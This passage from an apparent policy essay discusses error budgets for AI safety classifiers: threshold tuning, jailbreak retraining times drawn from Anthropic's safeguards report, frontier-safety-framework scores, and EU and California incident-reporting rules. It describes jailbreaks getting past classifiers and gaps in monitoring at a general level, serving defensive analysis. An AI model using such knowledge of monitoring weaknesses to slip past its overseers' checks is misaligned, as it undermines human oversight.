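Tightening means lowering the blocking threshold, for example from 0.50 to 0.40. About 400 exchanges a day score in that range, so daily flags would rise from about 1,095 to 1,495. The new threshold would catch a harmful exchange that scores 0.45 but not one that scores 0.01, so the engineer should check the scores of known misses before lowering the threshold. The change also resets the baselines for flags and margins.

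Rolling back is often a good first choice, because changes to live systems cause about 70% of outages at Google. But attackers can defeat a safeguard that hasn't changed, and restoring an earlier version won't help against them. Some responses have to be automatic. If the check stops running, the coverage budget lasts 43 minutes, and an engineer may need most of that time to wake up and find the cause.

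*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model for slower decisions. If a service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write an analysis of the incident and take at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the budget calculation.

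This policy allows a team to keep working on new features if a company-wide network problem or another team's service caused the outage. That exception is fair to the team, but it does not suit safeguards, because a missed weapons request is equally dangerous whoever caused the fault.

The budget has to cover repair as well as detection. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company responds to reports of new jailbreaks that get past its classifiers by generating variations with language models and retraining the classifiers on them. In a test on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, training on the earlier half reduced the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The retraining also raised the false positive rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

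Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deployment can take days. Anthropic expects such responses to often take 1 to 10 days in total. At 50 misses a day, the hypothetical service would have 500 in 10 days, over its budget of 300. The operator would need a temporary measure, such as restricting a feature, until the new classifier was ready.

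*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes putting such rules in a file that software can read and enforce. Each card lists what an AI agent may do, what to log, and limits that automatically trigger an audit or escalation when the agent exceeds them. A validation program rejects any card without at least one such limit, but it cannot check whether the limit is set at a sensible level.

### What developers have committed to

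Anthropic's May 2025 report is one of the more detailed public plans for checking that safeguards keep working. The company wrote it under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten. That version required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. The report lists what the company monitors, including publicly available jailbreaks, differences between products, and whether the classifiers cover the relevant topics. If a change could materially weaken the case for the safeguards, a designated officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company also reassesses the whole case at least once a year.

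The report gives one figure resembling an error budget. Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10, or 3 to 6 days a month. It would treat a period when its output classifiers were down and its models answered harmful requests as somewhat worse than a period with such a jailbreak. But the figure is a forecast, and exceeding it does not trigger a specific response. Anthropic wrote only that it would very likely notice if jailbreaks were far more common and could then consider costly remedies. It calls its list of possible responses examples "rather than commitments". The public version is redacted, so Anthropic may have more precise internal limits.

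Other companies had published less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest for monitoring whether safeguards remain effective, at 43%, while six companies scored 10% or less. No company scored above 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds, and none had published a measurable threshold, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

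The policies also lacked the basis for such a threshold, because no company had stated how probable a severe outcome could be before the risk became unacceptable. Some had quantified severity (xAI, for example, referred to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but a budget cannot be calculated without a tolerated probability. Stelling and colleagues assessed written policies and note that actual practice may differ.

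Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines that would fill some of these gaps. Operators would set a target for the mean time to detect an incident and decide in advance what happens if they miss it, such as an external audit. They would document how many false alarms and missed incidents they tolerate, and recalibrate their alert thresholds after every major update and on a fixed schedule, such as monthly or quarterly. To limit alert fatigue, they would prioritise alerts and merge duplicates, but no rule could suppress severe alerts or alerts about new types of anomaly. The guidelines let each operator choose the numbers. This is reasonable because services differ so much, but a company could set very lax limits and still comply.

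### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act has separate obligations for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

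The numbers in these laws are mostly deadlines for reporting incidents. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53 shortens its usual 15 days to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines matter only once someone has noticed an incident, and they do not specify how many misses or unchecked exchanges should trigger an alert.

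SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company that published a numerical alert threshold and a mandatory response would make its violations much easier to prove. The law may therefore discourage companies from publishing the numbers that outsiders would need to judge their monitoring.
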